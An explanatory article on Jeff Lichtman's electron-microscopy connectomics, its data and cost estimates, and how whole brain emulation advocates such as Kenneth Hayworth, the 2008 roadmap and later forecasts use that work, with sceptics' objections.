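# How Jeff Lichtman's brain-mapping work is used in debates over whole brain emulation

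## What did Lichtman's laboratory measure, and how much data would a human brain need?

Jeff Lichtman is a neuroscientist at Harvard University who maps the connections between nerve cells. He co-invented Brainbow, a technique that makes neighbouring nerve cells glow in different colours, but his laboratory is now best known for its work with electron microscopes, which show much finer detail. Its results often come up in debates about whole brain emulation, the idea of building a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Emulation is usually called mind uploading when the aim is to continue a particular person's mind.

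Anyone building such a model would need to know at least which nerve cells connect to which. A complete map of those connections in a brain, or in a piece of one, is called a connectome, and the field that makes such maps is called connectomics. Researchers published the first connectome in 1986, after about a decade of work. It mapped a roundworm with 302 nerve cells, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Lichtman's laboratory has reconstructed small pieces of mouse and human cortex, the brain's outer layer, and has used the size of its images to estimate how much data a whole brain would produce.

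### From tissue to wiring graph

An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than a few hundred nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a nerve cell's output, are narrower than that. In *Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*, a December 2024 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Lichtman said that Brainbow worked well in nerves outside the brain, but that fibres inside the brain are too close together for it.

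His group turned to serial-section electron microscopy. The researchers stain a block of tissue with heavy metals, which collect in the membranes around cells, and harden it in resin. A diamond knife then cuts slices about 30 nanometres thick, and a moving tape picks them up. Kenneth Hayworth developed an early machine of this kind, the ATLUM, with Lichtman's group. An electron microscope photographs each slice. In a single photograph, an axon is a small outline among thousands. The outline shifts a little from one slice to the next, and a person or a program can follow it through the slices to recover the axon's full shape.

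Lichtman, Pfister and Shavit (2014) write in *The big data challenges of connectomics* that taking the photographs is the easy part. Software then has to align the slices, which rotate and stretch on the tape. The next step is segmentation, which means marking which parts of the images belong to which cell. Programs sometimes split one cell into several or merge several into one. In 2014 they made about one of these mistakes per cubic micrometre, or a billion per cubic millimetre. People proofread the results to find and fix them. Other programs look for synapses, the junctions where one cell passes signals to another.

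The end product is a wiring graph, which lists cells and the connections between them. Lichtman and colleagues describe a fuller version, which keeps the position and thickness of each branch and the size of each synapse, and a simpler one with only neurons and their connections. They note that the extra anatomy may matter for simulating the circuit.

### The arithmetic of a cubic millimetre

All the data estimates depend on the size of a voxel, the smallest block of tissue that the images record as one value. In 2014 the laboratory used pixels 4 nanometres on a side and slices 30 nanometres thick. At that size, 250,000 pixels fit along a millimetre and 62.5 billion fit in a square millimetre, so at one byte per pixel the image of one slice takes up 62.5 gigabytes. A cubic millimetre contains 33,333 slices, so its images take up 2.08 million gigabytes, or about 2 petabytes.

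Time was the more pressing problem. The laboratory's microscope produced about 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of images a day, enough to cover 16 slices of one square millimetre each. At that pace, imaging a cubic millimetre would take about 6 years, and imaging a mouse's cortex, which is 112 cubic millimetres, would take more than 600. But Lichtman's group had just received a new microscope from Carl Zeiss that scanned with many electron beams at once. The group expected it to image about 1,000 slices a day, which would cut the time for a cubic millimetre to a little over a month. One such machine would still need at least a decade to image a mouse's cortex, and ten would need about a year.

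### The mouse cortex reconstruction of 2015

Kasthuri, Hayworth and colleagues (2015), in *Saturated Reconstruction of a Volume of Neocortex*, tried to identify everything in a piece of mouse cortex, including every axon, every dendrite (the branches that receive signals), the supporting cells, the synapses, and the packets of transmitter chemical inside the synapses. The fully reconstructed part was about 1,500 cubic micrometres and contained roughly 1,700 synapses. Lichtman puts the width of a nerve cell body at about 30 micrometres, and a sphere that wide fills some 14,000 cubic micrometres. The piece was therefore smaller than one cell body, and it contained lengths of axon and dendrite passing through rather than whole cells.

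The team used it to test Peters' rule, the idea that axons connect to whatever dendrites they happen to pass. If the rule held, a map of cell shapes would be enough to predict the wiring without seeing the synapses. Kasthuri and colleagues traced all the excitatory axons (those that push other cells towards firing) and looked at each place where one touched a dendritic spine, a small knob that receives signals. Only some of these contacts had a synapse, and closeness was not enough to tell which. Evidence from other brain regions and species is mixed, so the rule may do better elsewhere. Still, someone who wants the actual wiring of a particular brain can't safely infer it from which cells lie near each other, and has to image finely enough to see the synapses.

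Tracing by hand was also slow. In *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”*, the neuroanatomist Javier DeFelipe (2016) pointed out that an experienced person needed about 15 minutes to trace the 200 or so outlines in one cubic micrometre. At that rate, working around the clock, it would take about two years to trace the 64,000 cubic micrometres around the reconstructed piece and more than 28,000 years to trace a cubic millimetre. DeFelipe also objected that the data came from one animal and so could not support statistical conclusions, and he thought the approach impractical for modelling brain circuits. The laboratory's next large project relied on software instead of hand tracing.

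### The human cortex reconstruction of 2024

That project was a collaboration with Google, and the partners put the data online in 2021. According to Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021), the sample was then the largest piece of brain tissue from any species to be imaged and reconstructed in such detail. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues published the full account in a 2024 journal article, *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*.

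Surgeons removed the tissue from the left temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach the source of her seizures in the hippocampus underneath. It looked normal under a light microscope, though Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or of the drugs used to treat it. The sample was a slab about 3 millimetres long and 0.17 millimetres thick, with a volume of about one cubic millimetre. Its shape let the team cover all six layers of the cortex with only 5,019 slices.

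The images came to 1.8 petabytes raw and 1.4 petabytes after stitching and alignment. The slices averaged 33.9 nanometres thick, so the 2014 calculation predicts 1.84 petabytes per cubic millimetre, or 1.9 petabytes for the 1.05 cubic millimetres in the sample. The aligned images took up less because the knife compressed the tissue by 28% in the direction of cutting, leaving only about 0.76 cubic millimetres to photograph. At 1.84 petabytes per cubic millimetre, that volume gives 1.4 petabytes. The 2014 data estimate therefore held up well, but the imaging took a full year, as Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* reported, when the 2014 paper had hoped for about a month.

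The team counted 57,180 cells in the slab, including 16,087 neurons and about twice as many glia, the supporting cells. Software found about 150 million synapses. People checked a sample by hand and estimated that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which make the receiving cell less likely to fire.

When an axon connected to another cell, it nearly always did so through a single synapse (96.5% of cases), but a few pairs of cells had unexpectedly strong links, including one axon that made 53 synapses on the same neighbour. To test whether chance could explain this, Shapson-Coe and colleagues ran a simulation in which each axon kept its real path and number of synapses but placed them at random on any dendrite within reach. Strong pairs were much rarer in the simulation than in the tissue, so, as in the 2015 mouse study, nearness alone did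 not account for the wiring. The team also unexpectedly found that many triangular neurons in the deep layers each have one large dendrite pointing in one of two mirror-image directions, an arrangement whose purpose is unknown.

People have proofread very little of the 2024 data set. To compare two versions of the segmentation, the team corrected 104 neurons by hand, well under 1% of the total. In the version it went on to use, each neuron needed on average 257 corrections for wrongly merged pieces and 504 for wrongly split ones. If those neurons are typical, the whole slab would need around 12 million corrections. Shapson-Coe and colleagues call full manual proofreading infeasible for a single laboratory, and have opened the work to volunteers online. The slab is also so thin that many of its axons come from cells outside it, which no proofreading can recover. Only 2,743 of the neurons had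 as many as 3,000 synapses on their dendrites inside the sample, whereas Lichtman's rough figure for a typical neuron is input from 10,000 others.

### Scaling up to a mouse and a human

In 2014, Lichtman and colleagues made their own estimate, for the cortex only. They put the volume of a rat's cortex, with some of the white matter under it, at 500 cubic millimetres. At 2 petabytes per cubic millimetre, that comes to 1,000 petabytes, or one exabyte. A human cortex is about 1,000 times larger than a rodent's, so it would need about 1,000 exabytes, or one zettabyte (a trillion gigabytes).

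A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, according to *Revealing the Synaptic Hodology of Mammalian Neural Circuits With Multiscale Neurocartography*, a 2019 review, so imaging one would also produce about an exabyte of data. Lichtman describes a cubic millimetre as roughly a millionth of a human brain, so at 2.08 petabytes per cubic millimetre, a human brain would need about 2.1 zettabytes. Scaling by the number of neurons instead would put the human total nearer one zettabyte, since the same review gives 75 million neurons for a mouse and 86 billion for a human, a ratio of about 1,150. Volume is the better guide because neurons are spread more thinly in human cortex, and a microscope has to photograph everything between them too.

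Voxel size affects the estimate more than any of this. The table assumes one byte per voxel and brain volumes of 500 and 1,000,000 cubic millimetres.

| Voxel size in nanometres | Per cubic millimetre | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 10 (thinner slices, which Lichtman calls possible) | 6.3 petabytes | 3.1 exabytes | 6.3 zettabytes |
| 4 × 4 × 30 (2014 estimate) | 2.1 petabytes | 1.0 exabyte | 2.1 zettabytes |
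| 4 × 4 × 33.9, with compression (2024 human sample) | 1.3 petabytes | 0.7 exabytes | 1.3 zettabytes |
| 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 (light microscopy, 2025) | 0.4 petabytes | 0.2 exabytes | 0.4 zettabytes |
| 8 × 8 × 40 (MICrONS mouse cortex) | 0.4 petabytes | 0.2 exabytes | 0.4 zettabytes |

The last two rows come from other groups. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* describes MICrONS, a data set of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, whose makers reduced its resolution from about 4 nanometres to 8. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) traced neurons and their individual synapses in densely packed tissue, which had not been possible with a light microscope before. So voxels about five times larger than Lichtman's can be enough for at least some wiring maps. Lichtman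 uses small voxels partly by choice. In 2014 he and his co-authors argued that it is better to collect too much detail than too little, since nobody yet knows which details matter.

The wiring graph is far smaller than the images. Lichtman and colleagues estimated 8 terabytes for a small mammal's cortex, assuming 20 million neurons, 10,000 synapses per neuron, and 64 bytes per synapse. Those inputs multiply to 12.8 terabytes, but either total fits in the memory of a large computer system. At 64 bytes per synapse, the thousand trillion synapses in a human brain would take up 64 petabytes, about 30,000 times less than the images at the 2014 resolution.

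### Where the human figure comes from

Lichtman and Narayanan Kasthuri had already published the zettabyte figure in 2010, in what Goldstein (2012), in *The Strange Neuroscience of Immortality*, called "a small paper full of big numbers." They estimated that a human connectome would generate a trillion gigabytes of raw data. The same figure referred to the cortex alone in 2014 and to the whole brain again in the 2024 interview. The inconsistency matters little for such a rough estimate, since the two differ by a factor of about two, but anyone who quotes the number as precise should say whether they mean the cortex or the whole brain.

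Lichtman told Carroll that a zettabyte is about the digital content of the world in a year. That was roughly true in 2010 but is now well out of date. The market-research firm IDC estimated that people and machines created or copied between one and two zettabytes of data in 2010 and about 64 in 2020. At the 2020 rate, creating or copying a zettabyte took less than a week. People keep only a small part of this data, though, so storing a zettabyte would still be a huge undertaking.

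Imaging speed looks like the harder limit. In their 2014 paper, Lichtman and colleagues expected the new microscope to collect 2.5 terabytes an hour. At that rate, ten machines would need more than 4,000 years to collect a zettabyte. They concluded that a complete human cortex was out of reach unless imaging became faster.

### The whole-mouse project

Mapping a whole mouse brain is a nearer goal than mapping a human one. In December 2024 Lichtman said that a funded group of laboratories, with help from Google, was partway through five years of building and testing the tools. He thought they could probably start on a whole mouse brain in about five years (around 2029) and perhaps finish the imaging within about five more (around 2034). On that timetable, 2026 falls in the preparatory stage. According to Manning's Harvard news release, *Microscopic Brain Tissue Map Reveals Vast Neural Networks*,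 the team's next target after the human sample was only part of the mouse brain, the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory.

Whether five years of imaging is realistic depends on how fast the microscopes run in practice. Ten microscopes, each collecting 2.5 terabytes an hour, would produce an exabyte in a little under five years. But a year of imaging the human sample yielded 1.8 petabytes, less than a tenth of what one microscope would collect at that rate. At the slower pace, finishing in five years would take more than 100 microscopes, and Lichtman guessed that 10 or 15 exist in the world.

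## How did the 2008 roadmap and Kenneth Hayworth use this work?

The slicing machine that Kenneth Hayworth developed with Lichtman's group soon became part of the case for whole brain emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) relied on machines like it when they estimated how long imaging a human brain would take. Hayworth argued that dying people should be able to have their brains preserved, so that someone could scan and upload them once the technology exists.

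### From a garage to Harvard

Hayworth designed gyroscopes for spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before he started graduate school at the University of Southern California in 2003. In a July 2012 article for the Chronicle of Higher Education, Goldstein reported that Hayworth showed the faculty there his design for an automatic brain slicer, but none of them were interested. Hayworth joined a laboratory that studied human vision with brain scanners and built the slicer in his garage on nights and weekends. He spent six months and $10,000 of his own money getting a crude version to work.

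Hayworth put photographs online and wrote to John Fiala, a Boston University researcher who had called in 2002 for new ways to image whole brains. Fiala passed the link to Lichtman, who flew Hayworth to Harvard to give a talk. Fiala remembered that the talk met with "skepticism and even derision." Lichtman brought Hayworth back anyway to meet a group of electron microscope specialists, although Hayworth had never used an electron microscope.

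According to Hayworth, Lichtman was still sceptical when the two applied together for a grant from the McKnight Endowment Fund for Neuroscience. They won $200,000 in 2005. The McKnight Foundation's listing describes the project as a tool for collecting thousands of slices automatically, so that more laboratories could map connections in larger pieces of tissue. This is a general goal in neuroscience, and the listing does not mention emulation.

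Hayworth joined Lichtman's laboratory full time after finishing his doctorate in 2009, and left in April 2012 for the Janelia research campus in Virginia. Their work together is not evidence that Lichtman shares Hayworth's aims. Lichtman did not answer Goldstein's e-mailed requests for an interview. When Hayworth agreed to appear in a television programme about immortality, Lichtman would not allow filming on campus or let the programme identify him with Harvard. Hayworth told Goldstein that he kept his preservation work separate from his laboratory duties.

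### How the ATLUM works

ATLUM stands for Automatic Tape-Collecting Lathe Ultramicrotome. An ultramicrotome is a machine that cuts extremely thin slices. With older machines, each slice floated onto a small trough of water and someone had to scoop it up with an eyelash, which was too unreliable for anything but very small volumes of tissue.

In the ATLUM, a block of tissue sits on a steel axle and turns against a diamond knife, which shaves off one slice per turn. The block is typically 1 to 2 millimetres wide, 10 millimetres long and half a millimetre deep. Sensors hold the knife's position to within about 10 nanometres, so the slices can be less than 40 nanometres thick. Each slice still floats onto water, but a moving tape catches its front edge while the knife cuts the rest. Researchers then stain the slices on the tape and image them in a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a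 beam across the surface one point at a time.

Sandberg and Bostrom compared this with other methods for a block of 10 cubic millimetres, which they thought would be enough to trace a circuit in the visual cortex of a cat or monkey and try to emulate a few of its cells. The main alternatives photograph the top of a block, strip off a thin layer, and photograph the new surface. Each layer is gone after one photograph, so the microscope has to record everything in full detail the first time. Stain also penetrates a solid block poorly, which limited these methods to about 100,000 voxels a second. At that speed, 10 cubic millimetres would take around 2,000 years.

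Slices on tape take up more stain, so a microscope could image them about ten times faster, but the job would still take some 200 years. Keeping the slices would save more time, because a researcher could scan the whole tape coarsely in a few days, find a neuron of interest, and take detailed images only along its branches. Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that this might mean imaging a thousandth of the volume, which would cut the job to a few months.

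At the time, the ATLUM had sliced only 0.1 cubic millimetres. The comparison was also not fully independent, because Hayworth attended the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap and supplied its text on one of the rival methods. The 10-cubic-millimetre goal also proved harder than "near-term" suggested. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), current projects are still aiming for volumes of that size, about 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

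### The calculation for a human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom then made what they called a very tentative estimate for a whole human brain. Assuming pixels 5 nanometres on a side and slices 50 nanometres thick, they got 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels. That corresponds to a brain of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, a realistic size. Elsewhere they give 1.4 × 10²¹, which would need an unusually large brain. At one byte per voxel, the first figure is close to the one-zettabyte estimate that Lichtman and Kasthuri published two years later.

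They expected that only a tenth of the brain would need imaging at full resolution, because a microscope could scan the insides of cell bodies and the long fibre bundles in white matter more coarsely. That left 1.1 × 10²⁰ voxels. They imagined 1,000 microscopes, each with 1,000 electron beams that each recorded 1 million voxels a second. Together these would record 10¹² voxels a second and finish in about three and a half years. Slicing the brain would take another 1,000 machines about as long, provided each worked ten times faster than the ATLUM.

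The forecast for the microscopes was too high on the number of beams but about right on speed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a 1,000-beam microscope could arrive within ten years, because the chip industry was already developing machines with many beams. In *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (2015), Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, including Lichtman, described a 61-beam microscope. In *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (2019), Nickell and Zeidler reported a larger version meant for inspecting chips. The MultiSEM 706, which ZEISS sells for brain imaging and other work, has 91 beams.

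But each beam became much faster than the roadmap assumed. The MultiSEM 706 has imaged mouse brain from Lichtman's laboratory at up to 1.22 billion pixels a second, slightly more than the billion that Sandberg and Bostrom needed from each microscope.

Real projects run well below peak speed, though. Imaging the 2024 human sample took a year, at an average of about 57 million pixels a second. At that speed, 1,000 microscopes would need about 60 years to image a tenth of a human brain. Google described the microscope used for that sample as a 61-beam machine, so newer ones should be faster, but they probably won't sustain their peak speed day after day.

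Slicing has come closer to the forecast. Lichtman's laboratory later replaced the lathe with a commercial slicing machine and attached the tape collector to it, a combination called the ATUM. Hayworth, Morgan and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Imaging ATUM ultrathin section libraries with WaferMapper* that it could cut enough tissue each day to produce a petabyte of images. By their figures, that is about 0.7 cubic millimetres, some seven times the ATLUM's rate. At that rate, a thousand machines could slice a human brain in about five years.

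To use the ATLUM on a human brain, researchers would first have to cut the brain into 140,000 to 280,000 blocks of the machine's usual size. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that damage along the block edges could be the main source of lost data, since long axons cross many of these boundaries.

The roadmap's weakest assumption looks to be that nine-tenths of the brain needs only coarse imaging. Hayworth and colleagues also suggested a tenfold reduction in imaging in 2014, but for a study that followed connections between two brain regions and could ignore the rest of the tissue. Emulating a brain requires all of its connections. Without the reduction, the roadmap's 1,000 microscopes would take 35 years even at the speed it assumed. Lichtman's smaller voxels would multiply the work by another 2.6.

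The calculation also left out the work of turning images into a wiring graph, which the roadmap discussed separately. That work may be the larger cost. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites an estimate that proofreading would take more than 97% of the budget for mapping a mouse brain.

Other estimates of the number of microscopes vary enormously, mostly because they are based on different machines. Air & Space's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space*, a profile of Hayworth from around 2014, quoted a figure, apparently his, of "a million electron microscopes running in parallel for ten years." This figure was based on the technology of the time and voxels 10 nanometres on each side. Each microscope would have to image about 4 million voxels a second, a normal speed for a single-beam machine.

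Four years later, in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, Hayworth (2018) estimated that imaging a human brain would take several thousand multi-beam microscopes several years. He had switched to larger, 16-nanometre voxels, which cut their number to about a quarter. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* estimates that the work would take about 50,000 microscopes a decade without further gains in speed. At the pace of the 2024 human sample, roughly one cubic millimetre per microscope per year, finishing in a decade would take about 130,000 microscopes.

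### Hayworth's case for preserving brains

Hayworth argues that a person's identity lies in their connectome, that chemical fixation can preserve it, and that a later generation will be able to scan it and run it as an emulation. If the first two claims are right, people alive today can have their brains stored until the technology is ready.

Hayworth set out the first step in his essay *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010). He argued that what matters about a person is the memories, skills and ways of perceiving built up over a lifetime, and that the brain stores most of these in its synaptic connections. He considered the feeling of being a unique self from moment to moment a useful illusion, and concluded that an upload with the same memories would be the same person.

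Hayworth argued that a mind can survive without continuous brain activity, citing an operation in which surgeons cool the brain to 10°C and stop blood flow for up to an hour. Nerve cells stop signalling, yet patients have gone on to live normal lives. This is good evidence that the mind's information survives in the brain's physical structure. It doesn't show that the connectome alone is enough to preserve a mind, because these patients also keep the rest of that structure, including its molecular details.

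In 2018 Hayworth made a more detailed case from neuroscience, reviewing four memory systems, including the hippocampus (for events) and the amygdala (for emotional learning). He wrote that in the leading models of all four, the brain stores long-term memories by strengthening or weakening synapses on dendritic spines. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so a future scanner might estimate their strength from electron microscope images. For other electrical properties, an emulation could use typical values for each type of cell.

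For the second step, Hayworth favoured a method that McIntyre and Fahy had published in 2015. Doctors would pump glutaraldehyde through the patient's blood vessels, which would kill the patient almost at once but bind the proteins in each cell into a mesh that stops decay. An antifreeze would then allow storage at −130°C without ice crystals. He wanted hospitals to be able to offer this to terminally ill patients who choose euthanasia.

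To support the claim that glutaraldehyde preserves the pattern of connections between neurons, Hayworth cites five studies, including the 2015 mouse cortex reconstruction from Lichtman's group. The citation is fair, since Kasthuri and colleagues could not have traced the axons and synapses if fixation had scrambled them. But the reconstructed piece was far too small to show that fixation works evenly across a whole brain. In 2012 Hayworth told Goldstein that the same kind of procedure often failed on mice at Harvard, leaving "a stack of five mice that have gone bad." For whole brains, he relies on McIntyre and Fahy's work with rabbits and pigs.

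He also cites the paper by Eberle and colleagues, which Lichtman co-authored, to show that multi-beam microscopes exist. He cites other neuroscientists for the claim that people are their connectomes, so he uses Lichtman's work to support his case for preserving and imaging brains rather than his view of identity.

The 2024 human reconstruction could support the same point about preservation in human tissue, but it is limited evidence for Hayworth's plan. Surgeons took that small sample from a living patient and, as Popular Science reported, preserved it quickly. Preserving a whole brain is harder, and Lichtman has doubts about human tissue collected after death.

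To encourage research on preservation, Hayworth and John Smart founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010. It offered a prize, worth about $106,000 by 2012, for preserving the connectome of a large mammal. According to Mindful's *Would You Upload Your Brain to the Cloud?*, the foundation awarded $80,000 in 2018 to researchers who had preserved a pig's brain. In *The case for brain preservation*, a London Futurists podcast interview from early 2024, Hayworth still argued for chemically fixing human brains.

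Hayworth no longer relies on thin slices for scanning. His 2010 essay already describes using strips 100 micrometres thick. A microscope images the strip's surface, an ion beam removes the top 5 nanometres, and the cycle repeats 20,000 times per strip. This destroys the tissue, so researchers can't go back to a slice as they can with the ATLUM. But it records much finer detail in depth, which makes it easier for software to trace thin fibres. Hayworth told Goldstein that he moved to Janelia to work on this kind of imaging.

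Hayworth's predicted dates for uploading have changed little. In 2010 he wrote that it would probably be as common as laser eye surgery by 2110. In 2018 he told Mindful that the first successful upload was at least 50 years away (2068 or later) and that routine use would take 100 (about 2118). His 2018 paper includes a short story in which uploading is already routine in 2098. He doesn't derive any of these dates from the speed of microscopes or slicers, so they are better read as his personal judgement than as a forecast based on Lichtman's data.

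### Objections and replies

Sebastian Seung, a connectomics researcher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed testing claims like Hayworth's by asking whether we are our connectomes and whether preservation keeps the connectome intact. If the answer to either question is no, uploading a preserved brain can't work. Lichtman's reconstructions help answer the second question, but most of the critics Goldstein interviewed were worried about the first.

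Olaf Sporns, the neuroscientist who named connectomics, sat on the foundation's advisory board because he thought neuroscience needed better ways to preserve brains. He still called mind uploading "a fundamentally flawed idea." He said that connections have some relationship to personality and behaviour, but that he could not read even a complete map of someone's circuits like a book.

Hayworth answers this sort of objection in his 2018 paper: "We understand enough to know what needs to be preserved." Nobody has to be able to read the map today, as long as someone can read it later. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that neuroscience is too immature, but it depends on the map containing the necessary information.

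J. Anthony Movshon of New York University was doubtful, saying that brains are the signals that pass along connections, not the connections themselves. Hayworth can answer part of this by pointing to patients whose brain signals stop when they are cooled and later start again. Movshon's example of the roundworm is harder to answer. Its connectome has been fully mapped, but the same circuit can produce opposite responses depending on which chemicals are present, so the wiring alone would not predict which response the worm will make.

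Air & Space also quoted Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University, who thinks emulation is impossible in principle because the brain "is not computable." If he is right, a better map of the brain would not make emulation possible.

David Eagleman, another member of the advisory board, compared a connectome to a perfect street map of Manhattan, from which an alien would learn very little about what people do inside the buildings. He suggested that to copy a brain, we might need to know the state and position of individual proteins. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had listed a related question as a major unresolved issue, namely whether researchers can determine a synapse's strength and transmitter from its shape.

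Hayworth responds that glutaraldehyde holds most proteins in place too, so a future scanner could label and map the important ones. He also expects small errors in these details to matter little, because models of brain networks tend to tolerate noise. But he accepts possible exceptions, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, which may store some memories in the cell itself rather than in its synapses. He called the labelling step the most speculative part of his scanning plan up to that point. If emulation does need labelling, electron microscope images like Lichtman's would not be enough on their own, however many microscopes were available.

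## How do later forecasts and sceptics use the figures and reconstructions?

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008, nobody had imaged a cubic millimetre of human brain in enough detail to trace its wiring. Later forecasters can start from the 2024 reconstruction of human brain tissue and scale up its file size, its imaging time or the hours people spent correcting it. Some sceptics also use the work of Lichtman's laboratory, to show how much effort it takes to map a tiny piece of brain.

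### The 2025 update of the roadmap

In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and three co-authors review progress since 2008. They use the 2024 reconstruction to show how far human connectomics has come. They report that it covers about 0.00007% of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of images. The percentage is about right for a sample of one cubic millimetre and a brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres. One of their tables gives 0.000001%, which is 70 times too small and looks like a misprint. They cite the reconstruction under its first author's name, Shapson-Coe, so they use Lichtman's data without appealing to his opinion.

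They estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a whole human brain, close to the 2.1 zettabytes that follow from Lichtman's 2014 figures. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because they assume voxels 10 nanometres on each side, which hold about twice as much tissue as Lichtman's, but allow two bytes per voxel instead of one.

They don't think computing power is the main obstacle. Researchers have already simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. However, they estimated the wiring from brain scans, and the simulation ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary from the same project, identifies the main barrier as the need for "more and higher quality experimental data."

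Of the data an emulation would need, including wiring and chemistry, recordings of brain activity look the hardest to obtain, because they have to come from a living brain, whereas microscopes can work on preserved tissue for years. In mice, researchers have recorded up to a million neurons at once, a little over 1% of the brain, but only about twice a second. In people, a single probe has recorded about 100 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain at this level will never be achievable. Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

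The summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, could arrive within the decade. Such a project would probably cost a few hundred million dollars at most. The summary gives no date for a human emulation, and suggests only that governments and other funders might form a coalition to fund one in a decade or more, at a cost of at least $10 billion.

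### The falling cost per neuron

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. These figures cover everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* extends the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030 and compares it with budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The budgets are targets rather than price predictions. Dividing each one by the number of neurons in that brain shows how far the cost per neuron would have to fall.

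| Cost per neuron | Mouse brain (70 million neurons) | Human brain (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (recent zebrafish work) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $14 (meets the mouse budget) | $1 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $1.16 (meets the human budget) | $81 million | $100 billion |

The cost fell about 165-fold in nearly 40 years. Going from $100 to $1 by 2030 would take another 100-fold drop in about five years.

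The trend also mixes species, and mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than those of worms or fish. In the MICrONS mouse data, proofreading only the nearby branches of one cortical neuron's axon takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. So $100 per neuron was too low a starting point for a mammal with the methods used on that data set.

### Why estimates for a human brain differ

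The 2024 roadmap on neuroscience and AI safety that estimated 50,000 microscopes for a human brain also put the cost of a human connectome at $20 trillion to $59 trillion. It took the budget from a mouse-brain plan by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, and scaled it up by brain volume. Scaling by the number of neurons instead would roughly halve the estimate. In the mouse plan, proofreading would take 300,000 to 1 million person-years and use more than 97% of the money.

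The trillions are therefore what the job would cost with the methods of about 2023. The same roadmap suggests that a human connectome could be possible within ten years, for less than $1 billion, if new methods removed the need for proofreading. One candidate method gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, a kind of barcode, so that software can match up pieces of the same cell. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has tried this in mouse tissue and found that it made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

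Software for ordinary electron microscope images has also improved. In 2025 Michał Januszewski, a lead author on the 2024 human reconstruction, and colleagues introduced PATHFINDER. It generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons, then uses a second model to identify which of the resulting shapes are plausible. People using it could proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time.

A gain of that size could make it practical to correct every neuron in the human sample. Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, so all 16,087 would take about 56,000 hours. At 84 times the speed, one person working full-time could finish in about four months. But Januszewski and colleagues measured the gain on high-quality images from a different method, which removes tissue with an ion beam, and Lichtman's slices may be harder for the software to trace.

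Proofreading a whole brain's 86 billion neurons at 3.5 hours each would take about 300 billion hours, and an 84-fold gain would still leave about 1.8 million person-years of work. That figure is probably too low, because the slab cuts off many of its neurons' branches and a complete neuron would take longer to check. The same gain would reduce the $20 trillion to $59 trillion estimate to between $0.8 trillion and $2.5 trillion, mostly for imaging and other work besides proofreading. So by 2026 automated proofreading had greatly weakened the case for the highest cost estimates, but it had not brought the cost of a human connectome down to $100 billion.

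Estimates of data volume differ because they assume different voxel sizes. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, put the raw images of a human brain at 205.7 exabytes, about a tenth of the usual figure. They assume voxels 18 nanometres on each side, with 12 times the volume of Lichtman's. They treat this as about the largest voxel that still allows tracing, and warn that tracing also depends on good staining and undamaged tissue. At 2023 prices, hard disks to store these images would cost about $2.3 billion, and disks for Lichtman's 2.1 zettabytes would cost about ten times as much.

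Collins and colleagues also use the imaging speed of the 2024 reconstruction. At that speed, one microscope would need 438 years to image a mouse brain and 1.05 million years to image a human one. The fastest electron microscope they considered would still need about 333,000 years for a human brain. A project with $100 million could buy 200 of these and finish in 1,667 years.

They think a mouse connectome is feasible in about a decade, given enough money and fully automatic tracing. For a human brain, they don't expect electron microscopy to succeed for a very long time. They are more hopeful about expanding the tissue in a gel and imaging it with sheets of light, which might make a human connectome feasible in 25 to 50 years (about 2049 to 2074). That forecast is much less certain, because nobody has yet combined the fastest light microscopes with enough expansion to trace every neuron,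 and there is no good way to cut up a whole expanded brain.

### Forecasts about emulation and AI

People who worry about advanced AI discuss brain emulation on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Some hope that emulated people would be safer than other forms of AI, or could help control them. For this to work, emulation would have to arrive early enough.

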